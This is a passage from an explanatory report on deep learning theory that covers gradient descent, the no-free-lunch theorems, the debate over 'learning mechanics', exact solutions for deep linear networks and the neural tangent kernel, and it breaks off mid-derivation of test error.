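# Deriving neural network behaviour from stated assumptions, and where the derivations stop

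## What is to be derived, and why it is hard

Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically how neural networks learn. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The largest networks in use have hundreds of billions of weights and learn from trillions of fragments of text.

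The subject is about as old as neural networks. In the middle of the twentieth century, researchers asked what simple networks could represent. Statisticians then asked when a rule fitted to finitely many examples will hold for new ones, and their answers suited small, simple models. Those answers could not fully explain why large networks train as easily as they do, or why they do so well on new examples, and much of the field has since turned to studying the training process.

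Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they concede that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error. This is odd, because people wrote all the rules and nobody has to guess at them.

### The ingredients of a training run

An architecture, a dataset, an objective, a learning rule and an initialisation together determine a training run. The architecture is the form of the function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of all the weights. It usually consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The width is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth is the number of layers. The dataset is a list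 of examples, each an input x with a desired output y, drawn from a larger source that nobody can write down in full. The objective is the loss L(θ), a number that grows as the outputs get worse. The initialisation is the weights' starting values, which are usually random.

The basic learning rule is gradient descent. One step of it reads

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old)).

The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. The step moves the weights opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate η scales the size of the move.

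The smallest network is f(x) = wx, which has one weight. Its training data here is one example, with input 2 and desired output 6. The loss is half the squared error, and w starts at 1. The output is then 2, which is 4 too low, and the gradient is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 1.8, the second moves it to 2.28, and later steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large network uses the same arithmetic with more weights. Engineers add refinements, such as using a few random examples at each step, but they write those down too, and they can record every weight and gradient during training. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity.

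Training aims at generalisation, which is good performance on examples not used in training. The usual measure is the test error, the error on such examples. A low loss on the training examples is a means to this end but is not enough, because a network that merely stored those examples would reach zero loss and be useless on new ones.

Training a network is, in a sense, already a derivation of its behaviour, because it starts from stated premises and reaches a definite result by arithmetic. But the derivation is long, and its result covers one architecture, one dataset and one random initialisation. A theory has to improve on this by reaching the answer with much less computation or by covering many runs at once, so that someone can predict the effect of doubling the network's width without training the wider network.

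### Five kinds of result

The word "theory" covers results of quite different strength, and the one-weight network is enough to show most of them.

An exact solution is a formula that gives the weights after any number of training steps without computing the steps in between. In the example, each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 0.6, so after t steps w = 3 − 2 × 0.6ᵗ.

A limit describes what a system approaches as some quantity becomes very large or very small. Suppose the learning rate shrinks and the number of steps grows so that their product stays at 0.2. Two steps at a learning rate of 0.1 leave 36% of the original distance, and twenty steps at 0.01 leave 44.2%. The limit is e^(−0.8), or 44.9%. This limit is called gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Theorists like it because smooth motion is easier to solve than jumps, but at the learning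 rate actually used, 0.1, it is off by about nine percentage points.

An average-case prediction gives the typical outcome when chance plays a part. Suppose the network is trained on 100 examples, all with input 2, and each desired output is 6 plus random noise of variance 1. The trained network's output is then the mean of the 100 noisy desired outputs, and its squared distance from 6 is 1/100 on average. The error for a particular set of examples may be larger or smaller.

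A worst-case bound is attractive because it holds whatever the source of the data. Suppose a learner must pick one of 1,000 fixed rules for sorting inputs into two classes, and receives 1,000 examples drawn independently. A standard argument shows that, with probability at least 95%, no rule's test error exceeds its training error by more than about 7 percentage points.

Finally, some proofs concern a single trained network. If the run stops after two steps, when w = 2.28, the output differs from 3x by at most 0.72 for every input between −1 and 1. Proving this requires only the finished weights, not probability or a dataset. Researchers have carried out such proofs for small networks trained on arithmetic, and this report discusses those proofs near the end.

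These kinds of result are poor substitutes for one another. An accurate average-case prediction can leave an unlucky run unexplained. Worst-case bounds can be true but much too loose to use, and Huang and Deng (2026) write in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that classical worst-case guarantees often fail to explain how networks with far more weights than examples behave in practice. Simon and colleagues want accurate averages and are willing to give up rigour to get them. That choice makes sense for someone who wants to know what usually happens, but it is a real sacrifice for someone who needs assurance about one deployed system.

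### Planets, gases and neurons

The one-weight network was easy because no other weight affected its weight's motion. If we add a second weight in series, so that f(x) = abx, the gradient for a becomes (abx − y)bx, which contains b. The gradient for b likewise contains a, so each weight's motion depends on the other's current value. With hundreds of billions of weights, this is what physicists call a many-body problem, which means predicting a system of many parts when each part's motion depends on the others.

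Gravity is the classic case. Newton's laws give a closed formula for the orbits of two bodies, such as a star and one planet. For three bodies no general closed formula exists, and most starting positions lead to chaotic motion, in which tiny initial differences grow until they dominate. In 1912 Karl Sundman found a solution in the form of an infinite series, but it converges so slowly that a 1930 calculation put the number of terms needed for astronomical work at 10 to the power of 8,000,000 or more. The series is an important theoretical result, but it doesn't shorten the calculation, so astronomers integrate the orbits step by step on a computer, much as engineers train networks.

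A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, too many to track individually, but its pressure obeys a simple law, PV = nRT. Pressure is an average over many collisions, so the variations between individual molecules mostly cancel. If the contributions are independent, the relative fluctuation in the average shrinks as one over the square root of their number. Physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many particles and apply it to real containers, where the error is too small to notice.

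Molecules in a dilute gas barely influence one another, so the gas law alone would not help with weights that do influence one another. A mean-field description adds the idea that each part responds to the average of all the others instead of to each one. For example, a star in a galaxy moves, to a good approximation, in the smoothed-out gravity of the rest. The average determines how each star moves, and the moving stars make up the average, so the two have to agree. This gives one consistency condition to solve in place of billions of separate pulls.

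In a network, the weights or whole neurons correspond to particles, and gradients correspond to forces. Strictly, a gradient determines how far a weight moves rather than how much it accelerates, so a weight behaves like a bead sinking through honey. The quantities that correspond to pressure are totals and averages such as the loss, the test error or the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction.

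A mean-field description might work for a network with a single hidden layer because each neuron is affected by the others only through their average. If the output f(x) is the average of the contributions of n neurons, then for a squared loss the gradient for one neuron is the error f(x) − y multiplied by a factor that contains no other neuron's weights. As n grows, the random part of the average f(x) fades, and it becomes enough to describe the population of neurons as a whole. In deeper networks, neurons also act on one another through the layers between them, which is harder to track, though mean-field descriptions exist there too.

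It is less clear how far the comparison holds. Huang and Deng give a full set of correspondences, with the loss as energy and the randomness of the training steps as temperature. But they warn that the loss is not strictly an energy, since it depends on the data, and that the noise in training need not bring the system to equilibrium. A layer also has far fewer than 10²² neurons. If neurons were independent, a layer of 10,000 would still show chance deviations of about 1%. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a post by Imbue, where Simon works, calls infinite-width approximations meaningful at that width. That finite networks approximate infinite ones is a hypothesis, which the section on finite width examines.

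### Why some premise about the data is unavoidable

Suppose a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we know that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses this example to prove a no-free-lunch theorem by counting. Each of the other 16 inputs can go to any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them send 0 to 0, and the same number send it to each other value. Averaged over all the functions that fit the data, every method of guessing where 0 goes is therefore right one time in 19.

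The same count applies to any finite problem. With n inputs, k possible outputs and m observed inputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and they divide equally among the k outputs at every unobserved input.

Family size doesn't show that f(x) = x is simpler than its rivals. One rival, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken as the remainder after division by 19, also fits all three observations but sends 0 to 9. The rule f(x) = x belongs to the family of 361 rules of the form ax + b, whereas there are 130,321 rules of cubic form. But Ebtekar and colleagues build another family of 361 rules, all cubics with the same leading terms, that includes the rival. Choosing a small family guards against overfitting, a test error far above the training error, but doesn't determine which small family contains anything close to the truth.

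Experience alone does not help either, because a learner can use past problems to solve new ones only if it already favours some connections between them. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from inputs to outputs, that survive a day only if they answer that day's input correctly. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those right. But if the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input on day four.

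In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every learner that works from data alone needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some functions over others. But they object to weighting all functions equally, because they argue that this in effect assumes learning is impossible, and nobody has given a reason to assume that. Their objection seems right. David Wolpert, who proved the best-known version of the theorem in the 1990s, describes performance in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) as an inner product, a measure of alignment between the learner's preferences and the functions that actually occur. The theorem leaves this alignment open, so anyone who uses it to derive performance has to supply the alignment as a premise.

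One candidate, from Ebtekar and colleagues, is to favour short computer programs, in an idealised scheme that no computer can carry out exactly. Simon and colleagues look for regularities in the data that networks succeed on. For example, many kinds of image and sound share similar statistics across scales, and word frequencies follow the same sort of power law in many languages. A derivation of the training loss can take the training data as given, but a derivation of test error needs a premise about examples outside that data. Even the worst-case bound above assumed independent draws from a single source, and it limited the gap between training and test error without guaranteeing that either would be small.

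### The dispute over a "learning mechanics"

In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors set out a programme for the physicists' approach, which they named learning mechanics. They describe a theory that starts from the written rules of training, makes numerical predictions of coarse averages and tests them by experiment. They expect it to relate to neural networks roughly as physics relates to living things. Mechanistic interpretability, a separate discipline that takes trained networks apart to find their working mechanisms, would play the part of biology.

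They give five kinds of evidence. First, some simplified networks have exact solutions. Second, others become simpler when their width or depth is taken to infinity. Third, certain measured averages follow simple laws. The best known are the scaling laws, which are power laws relating loss to model size, data and computation. Fourth, theory has clarified some training settings, so engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it to set the rate for a large one. Fifth, networks built differently often end up similar. For example, two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly the same picture from the same random noise.

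Of these strands, the exact solutions and the limits are derivations, but from premises that working networks do not fully meet. The scaling laws and the resemblances between networks are observations that still need a derivation. Simon and colleagues say that no one can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws from the properties of the data and the network. They also report recent work in which the resemblance between networks' internal representations depends heavily on the measure used. Alexander Atanasov, one of the co-authors, discussed a related study in Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA* and drew a fair comparison with astronomy, where Kepler found the laws of planetary motion before Newton explained them; deep learning may still be at Kepler's stage.

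Simon and colleagues anticipate several objections. They answer the complaint that capable people have tried for decades by saying that large networks are recent, that more researchers from more fields now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades. They grant that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model, but expect theories of single components to be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole model. They think study at every level will be necessary, in response to people who hold that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. They doubt that AI systems working alone will suddenly solve the problem first, and think human oversight of such systems will need a theory people can read.

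*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the paper but rejects its title. The reviewer finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one, because the research has so far mostly explained what experimenters already knew. The exception is the rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones, which the reviewer thinks engineers could have found by experiment or with a much simpler model. The reviewer also reports hearing from deep learning engineers that academic theory of this kind has not helped with large language models. Imbue, however, says that the rule for carrying over settings is now used to train such models at production scale. The first claim is hearsay and the second comes from an interested party, so both are weak evidence.

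The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm inside a particular network, and so could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They say their theory will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself, but hope it will give a firmer foundation to the field that does study such mechanisms. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a theory of averages deserves to be called a theory of deep learning. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that theory often relies on stylised models and limits far from the leading systems, and that researchers should treat it as partial and let experiments stand on their own.

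A commenter under the review instead attributes the shortage of results to the lack of a theory of data. If sophisticated theories of the learning process still connect so badly with the largest models, the commenter argues, the complexity probably lies in the data. Almost any material behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but the load at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the flaws in that piece. What a language model can do may be more like the breaking load, and depend on the particulars of its data. Writing Ruby code is plainly more like writing Python code than designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to derive that from the loss functions of the three tasks.

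The reviewer is unconvinced, and points out that a rock exposed to the same data learns nothing, so the learner must matter too. Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary. Wolpert's inner product supports this, because an alignment depends on both of the things aligned, but it doesn't show which will be harder to describe, or whether anyone can describe natural data compactly at all. Simon and colleagues could at least be proved wrong, because they list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, including calculating the exponents of scaling laws before anyone has measured them.

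## Deep linear networks: training solved exactly

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the nonlinear function in each neuron. It multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another. Each matrix counts as a layer, so a two-layer network computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. Since a product of matrices is itself a matrix, extra layers don't let the network represent anything that one layer could not, and they have no practical use. Theorists study deep linear networks because training them is still a many-body problem, as it was for f(x) = abx.

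Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved that problem with a formula for the weights at every moment of training. The formula and the behaviour they drew from it rest on six premises:

- The neurons apply no nonlinear function.
- The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the training examples.
- Training follows gradient flow.
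- The inputs are "whitened", meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance (here 1).
- The weights start small, and adjacent layers start balanced, with weights of equal size.
- The initial weights are aligned with the task, so that each of the patterns described below has its own path through the network.

A working language model violates nearly all of these.

### Splitting a task into patterns

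When a linear network is trained with a squared loss, the training data affect the gradients only through two covariance matrices. Σxx contains the covariances among the input components, and Σyx contains those between the target output components and the input components. Whitening the inputs turns Σxx into the identity matrix, so the gradients then depend on the data only through Σyx.

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of patterns. Each pattern links one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value is the strength of that link. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

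Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and each output has a covariance of 2.5 with its own input and 1.5 with the other. These covariances can be split into two patterns. In the stronger pattern, which has strength 4, both inputs rise together and both outputs rise with them. In the weaker pattern, which has strength 1, one input rises while the other falls, and the outputs do the same. Adding the two patterns gives back the original covariances, because (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

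### Growth of a single pattern

Because of the alignment premise, a pattern of strength s travels along one path, with a weight a in the first layer and b in the second. The network's learned strength for the pattern is u = ab, and the pattern contributes (s − u)²/2 to the loss. Gradient flow therefore gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Time is in units of the training time constant, which is one over the learning rate, so t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The product rule turns the two equations into du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the layers are balanced, a = b and a² + b² = 2u, so

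du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from populations that grow towards a ceiling. If the learned strength starts at u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

The curve is S-shaped. While u is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, but this looks like no progress because its starting value u₀ is close to zero. Then u rises steeply and levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

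With u₀ = 0.001, the pattern of strength 4 is half learned at about t = 1.04 and the pattern of strength 1 at about t = 3.45, or after roughly 104 and 345 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. By t = 1.61 the network has learned 99% of the stronger pattern and only 2.5% of the weaker one. The loss starts near 8.5, drops to about 0.5, stays there for a while and then falls to zero. During this plateau the network's two outputs are nearly equal, because it has learned that they rise together but not yet how they differ.

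A one-layer network has no such stages. Its equation is du/dt = s − u, and both patterns reach half strength at t = ln 2, or 0.69. The two-layer network learns in stages because its equation has the extra factor 2u, through which each layer's weights set the speed at which the other layer learns. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, call this the dynamical feedback principle. It makes patterns that have already grown grow faster, so the strong patterns get further ahead of the weak ones.

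More layers sharpen the effect. With L balanced layers, the same derivation gives du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u). The table shows when each pattern reaches half strength if the product of all L layers starts at 0.001.

| Layers of weights | Pattern of strength 4 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 9.15 |

Training time need not keep growing with depth. If the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L, the equation approaches a fixed form as the number of layers L increases, and the number of training steps stays finite. This requires that the starting product of the weights not shrink as layers are added, so in a very deep network the weights along every path must start close to 1. Saxe and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that training time levelled off as they added layers.

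The waits happen near saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the loss still falls in some direction. The point where every weight is zero is a saddle point. Training a deep linear network can be slow, but every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. Huang and Deng note two limits on this result. It holds for squared loss but not for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and deeper networks can have saddles so flat that the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. The three-layer network above starts near one of these flat saddles.

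### Strong patterns first

The preference for strong patterns may help a network generalise. Suppose the pattern of strength 1 is an accident of the training sample and new examples will contain only the other pattern. If training stops at t = 1.61, the network has learned nearly all of the real pattern and hardly any of the accidental one. A one-layer network would have learned the same proportion of both, no matter when training stopped. Simon and colleagues call this benefit a hypothesis, which seems right because it assumes that real structure in the data is stronger than noise.

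Simon and colleagues also list conditions that researchers have found to strengthen the preference, including small initial weights, greater depth, the noise from using a few random examples per step, and an explicit penalty on large weights.

Each tenfold reduction in the starting strength u₀ delays a pattern by about 1.15/s, which adds 0.29 to the wait for the strong pattern and 1.15 to the wait for the weak one. If both start at 0.5 instead, the weak pattern is half learned before training begins, and learning no longer happens in stages. The formula is exact in both cases, but the stages appear only with small initial weights.

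The same order of learning interests psychologists. The review chapter *Neural networks* (2023) describes how they have long used deep networks to model how infants acquire concepts. In a table of living things and their properties, the strongest patterns separate the broadest groups, so a deep linear network would learn to tell plants from animals before it could tell one bird from another.

### What the layers conserve

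The equations for a and b also imply that a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab). Their difference, a² − b², therefore stays constant, so the layers keep whatever imbalance they start with.

Scaling a up and b down by the same factor leaves the product ab, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Gradient flow never moves along a direction in which the loss is constant, so this symmetry keeps a² − b² fixed. For whole layers, the conserved quantity is the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) proves this without assuming whitened inputs. A similar law holds for nonlinear neurons that replace negative inputs with zero. Scaling such a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, so the difference between the sums of their squares stays constant.

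The assumption of gradient flow is harder to relax. An ordinary gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(s − ab)², so the imbalance slowly shrinks instead of staying constant. With η = 0.01 and s = 4, it shrinks by at most 0.16% per step. Larger steps are a bigger problem because the sharpness can rise during training until the steps overshoot, as the section on the edge of stability explains.

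Nam and colleagues use the conserved quantity to explain neural collapse in image classifiers. When ResNet-18, a standard image network, was trained on ten classes of picture, its last layer of neurons came to represent each class by a single vector, although it had room for many more dimensions. Nam and colleagues treat everything before the last layer as one freely adjustable matrix, so the system becomes a two-layer linear network. If the weights start small, the conserved difference is close to zero, so the two matrices must end with the same rank, which is the number of independent directions they use. The last layer needs ten directions for ten classes, so the features use ten as well. The paper presents this as an informal derivation and cites rigorous versions for the simplified model. The derivation does not establish how closely a real network resembles a freely adjustable matrix.

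### Unequal layers

Dominé and colleagues dropped the premise that adjacent layers start equal. Their networks start with W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI, which gives every path the same imbalance λ. For one aligned pattern, b² − a² = λ, and the earlier equation for u becomes

du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u).

Setting λ = 0 recovers the S-shaped curve. When λ is large, the square root is nearly constant, and u approaches s exponentially at the rate |λ|, whatever the strength of the pattern. In the running example, even λ = 2 brings the two half-way times to about 0.24 and 0.33. So depth produces the stages only if the layers' weights are also of similar size. Otherwise the layer with larger weights hardly moves and the other learns almost as if it were alone, which is a version of the fixed-feature regime discussed in the next section. Dominé and colleagues prove that a common random initialisation approaches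 this regime as networks become very wide.

The equation also explains why a network can stall when it relearns. Suppose it has learned u = s and the target then changes to −s, so u has to pass through zero. If λ = 0, the speed of learning falls to zero as u does, and the network stalls at the saddle. In simulations, it escapes only because of rounding errors, and very slowly. For any other λ, u passes through zero at a speed proportional to |λ|.

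*Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) had already done without the alignment premise. It gave exact solutions for networks whose weights already encode something, but still required equal layers. The premise matters little for small random weights anyway, because the network aligns itself with the strongest pattern while the weights are still tiny. During that period, the part of the weights along a pattern of strength s grows like e^(st). By the time the part along a pattern of strength 4 has grown thirtyfold, the part along a pattern of strength 1 has little more than doubled. When Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks from small random weights on a set of 32 input patterns, the learning curves stayed close to the formula.

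### Correlated inputs

Apart from special cases, the exact solutions still require whitened inputs. Without whitening, the error that drives learning changes from Σyx − W₂W₁ to Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx, and the extra matrix generally mixes the patterns, so what the network has learned about one pattern affects how it learns the others. Dominé and colleagues state that relaxing this assumption prevents an exact description.

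The equations can also be solved in the special case where the inputs vary by different amounts along the patterns' own directions. If the variance along a pattern is v, the pattern's strength u follows du/dt = 2u(s − vu). The final strength is s/v, but the early growth rate depends only on s. The network can therefore learn a weak relationship early if the input involved is highly variable. With s = 4 and v = 4, the final strength is only 1, yet the pattern is half learned at t = 0.86, compared with t = 3.45 when s = 1 and v = 1.

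For the general case, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) predicts the stages of training rather than the exact curve. The method applies to two-layer networks that start from vanishingly small weights, and it treats each neuron as either dormant or active. Neurons affect one another only through the network's remaining error. Dormant neurons are too small to change that error, so each turns independently towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the error. The first to grow to a set size becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the loss together until they can reduce it no further, and the cycle repeats with the dormant neurons responding to the new error. This avoids the many-body problem because the neurons barely interact during each plateau in the loss.

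For linear networks with correlated inputs, the method predicts the order of the stages, their timing and the loss after each. Each stage lowers the loss by half the output variance that its pattern explains. With whitened inputs that variance is s², which gives the losses of 8.5, 0.5 and 0 in the running example. Kunin and colleagues tested the method on random linear tasks with inputs of very unequal variance, including tasks in which the correlations did not line up with the patterns. Its predictions tracked the measured strengths well, but they state the result as a conjecture. The only networks for which they have proved that the method agrees with gradient flow are diagonal linear networks, where each input has only its own pair of weights.

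The same procedure also works for some networks that are not linear in their inputs. One is a simplified form of attention, the component of language models that compares different parts of a text. When trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input, it learns the directions in which the examples' inputs vary most, one at a time, starting with the direction of greatest variation. Another is a network with squaring neurons trained on modular addition, which a later section discusses.

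### Nonlinear networks

The two tables of covariances are not enough to describe the task when the neurons are nonlinear. A nonlinear neuron's weights determine which examples it responds to, so the averages that drive learning change as the weights change, and no general formula for the training curve is known.

For example, suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random, and the desired output is their product. The output has zero covariance with either input, so Σyx is zero and the linear theory has no pattern to learn. A deep linear network that starts near zero stays there, because no linear function does better than outputting zero. But a nonlinear network with a few neurons can represent the product exactly.

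The theory works better on tasks that do have linear patterns. Saxe and colleagues repeated their simulation on the 32 input patterns with tanh neurons, which flatten large values, and saw similar but somewhat delayed S-shaped curves. As further support, *Neural networks* reports that in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels, design choices that work for deep linear models also work for strongly nonlinear ones.

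The plain linear theory fails on parity tasks, which involve determining whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Nam and colleagues describe their earlier work in which a two-layer nonlinear network learned many such tasks at once, some much more frequent than others. They modelled each task, or skill, with its own pair of weights, so that every skill followed the S-shaped equation. After they calibrated the model on the first skill alone, it predicted when the network would acquire the others as training time, data or network size increased.

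The model predicted the timing successfully, but it took each parity function as a ready-made feature, whereas the nonlinear network had to build those functions from raw bits. Nam and colleagues suggest that the two match because the skills differ greatly in frequency, so they are learned at different times and don't interfere with each other. If so, the agreement should weaken for skills of similar frequency.

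The linear theory is misleading about nonlinear networks in at least one respect. It treats the layers symmetrically, so a large imbalance in either direction leads to exponential learning with little change in the features. Dominé and colleagues point out that in a nonlinear network, giving the later layer larger weights speeds up feature learning instead. Training then concentrates on the first layer, which changes which inputs each neuron responds to.

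Nam and colleagues nevertheless argue that researchers should exhaust linear models before attributing a phenomenon to nonlinearity. Their best example is grokking, in which a network performs well on new examples only long after it has fitted the training data. Researchers first associated grokking with peculiarities of arithmetic tasks, but later work traced it to a late shift from nearly fixed features to changing ones, which linear models can reproduce. Trying linear models first is sensible, but the parity example shows a limit, since a linear model can describe the growth of a supplied feature but cannot create a nonlinear one. Simon and colleagues survey several solvable models that are nonlinear in both weights and data. They find that each describes one part of the behaviour under its own assumptions, and that no framework yet joins them.

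## Very wide networks with fixed features: predicting test error

A very wide network of ordinary nonlinear neurons computes a nonlinear function of its input, but its weights can move so little during training that, unlike in a deep linear network, the output changes almost linearly with them. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that training becomes a linear problem when such a network is infinitely wide. Researchers have since combined this result with a theory of test error. The main premise is that the network's features stay as they were at initialisation, which is why researchers call this kind of training "lazy".

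### A linear equation for the training errors

If the weights θ stay close to their initial values θ₀, a first-order expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The expansion is a linear model with these derivatives as its features. The features can depend on the input in a complicated way, but they don't change during training.

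The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the derivatives at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how far a training step that corrects the output at x′ also shifts the output at x. For the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the derivatives with respect to a and b are bx and ax, so K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. The factor a² + b² set the speed of learning in the previous section, and its growth produced the S-shaped curve.

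Let eⱼ be the output minus the desired output on training example j, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Under gradient flow the weights move at the rate −Σ eⱼ ∇f(xⱼ). By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xⱼ) eⱼ,

where the sum runs over the training examples. This equation is exact for any network, but it is hard to solve because K depends on the weights. If K is constant, the training errors obey the linear equation de/dt = −Ke, in which K is the table of kernel values between the training examples.

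For example, suppose there are two training examples, with a kernel value of 2 between each example and itself and 1 between the two. Equal errors shrink together at rate 3, while equal and opposite errors shrink at rate 1. Errors that start at 4 and 2 have a common part of 3 and an opposite part of 1, so after one unit of time they are 0.52 and −0.22. The second error has overshot zero because correcting the first example also moved the output on the second, but both errors eventually shrink to zero.

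With more examples, the errors split in the same way into combinations that each shrink exponentially at their own rate. The trained network's prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and the training inputs, plus a random term left over from the network's initial output. The weights are chosen so that the sum fits every training example, and the random term is zero at the training inputs. Predicting with the weighted sum alone is called kernel regression, which statisticians knew long before anyone connected it with training neural networks.

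### Why the kernel stops changing

A network with one hidden layer of m neurons can be scaled so that its output is 1/√m times the sum of the neurons' contributions. If every weight starts at a random value of size about 1, the contributions have random signs, so their sum is of size √m and the initial output is of size 1.

In a layer of m neurons, the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is of size 1/√m. Each weight therefore moves by about 1/√m during training, or roughly 0.01 in a layer of 10,000 neurons. Each move changes the output by only about 1/m, but the changes from all m neurons are in the same useful direction and add up to a change of size 1. The kernel is an average over the neurons. At initialisation, its random part shrinks as the width grows. During training, each term in the average changes by about 1/√m, so the average cannot change by much more than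 that. Jacot and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks one layer at a time.

The result rests on three main premises:

- The hidden layers are infinitely wide, while the number of examples and the training time stay fixed.
- Each layer divides its sums by the square root of the width, as above. Under a different scaling, which the next section describes, features change even at infinite width.
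- Training follows gradient flow. A step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies an error that shrinks at rate r by 1 − ηr, so the error grows if η exceeds 2/r.

The proof also assumes a smooth nonlinear function. Jacot and colleagues doubt that this is necessary, and their experiments used a non-smooth one, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They prove that every rate is positive for inputs of equal length and most nonlinear functions, so the loss of the limiting network falls to zero. This explains why large networks train easily, at least in this limit.

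In their experiments, the kernel became more stable as the width grew. After 200 training steps, the kernel of a four-layer network had visibly grown at a width of 500 but had hardly changed at 10,000. On 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, the function learned fastest was almost constant, and its rate was 42 times the next largest, so a wide network would learn the average output long before it distinguished the digits.

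### How much of each pattern the network learns

We assume here that new examples come independently from the same source as the training examples. Given that source, a kernel splits functions of the input into patterns. A function φ is a pattern with eigenvalue λ if averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over inputs x′ from the source gives λφ(x). The patterns are uncorrelated, and a target function the kernel can express is a sum of patterns with strengths vᵢ.

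Suppose the target is a single pattern, and let p be the fraction of it that appears in the trained network's function. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, proved that without any penalty, the values of p for all the patterns add up to n, the number of training examples. This is because refitting the learned function to its own values at the training inputs would return the same function, so fitting is a projection onto n dimensions. A kernel that learns some patterns better must therefore learn others worse. The result is related to the no-free-lunch theorem but is sharper, because it averages over one complete set of patterns instead of over every possible function.

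To find each pattern's share, separate its contribution from the rest of the kernel table. Let φ list the pattern's values at the training inputs, and let A be the table with the pattern's contribution removed. A standard matrix identity then gives p = λ/(λ + 1/q), where q = φᵀA⁻¹φ. So far this is exact. The approximation is to treat the patterns' values as independent Gaussian random numbers. In that case q is an average over many examples, and removing one pattern of many barely alters A, so q is nearly the same for every pattern. Writing κ for 1/q and using the fact that the shares add up to n gives

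n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

This is a mean-field description, like those used for stars in a galaxy. The patterns affect one another only through κ, which must be consistent with their combined shares.

If there are ten strong patterns with eigenvalue 1, a thousand weak ones with eigenvalue 0.01, and 100 training examples, the solution is κ = 0.1. The network learns 1/1.1, or 91%, of each strong pattern and 0.01/0.11, or 9%, of each weak one. The strong patterns account for 9.1 units of learning and the weak patterns for the other 90.9.

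### The test error

The unlearned part of the target contributes Σ(1 − pᵢ)²vᵢ² to the average test error E. Random noise in the desired outputs, with variance σ², contributes σ² because new examples are noisy too. The remaining contribution comes from the particular training set, which makes the learned strength of each pattern scatter around its average. The variance of this scatter is Epᵢ²/n. It contains E itself because anything the network has failed to learn acts like noise on the rest. Adding the three parts and solving for E gives

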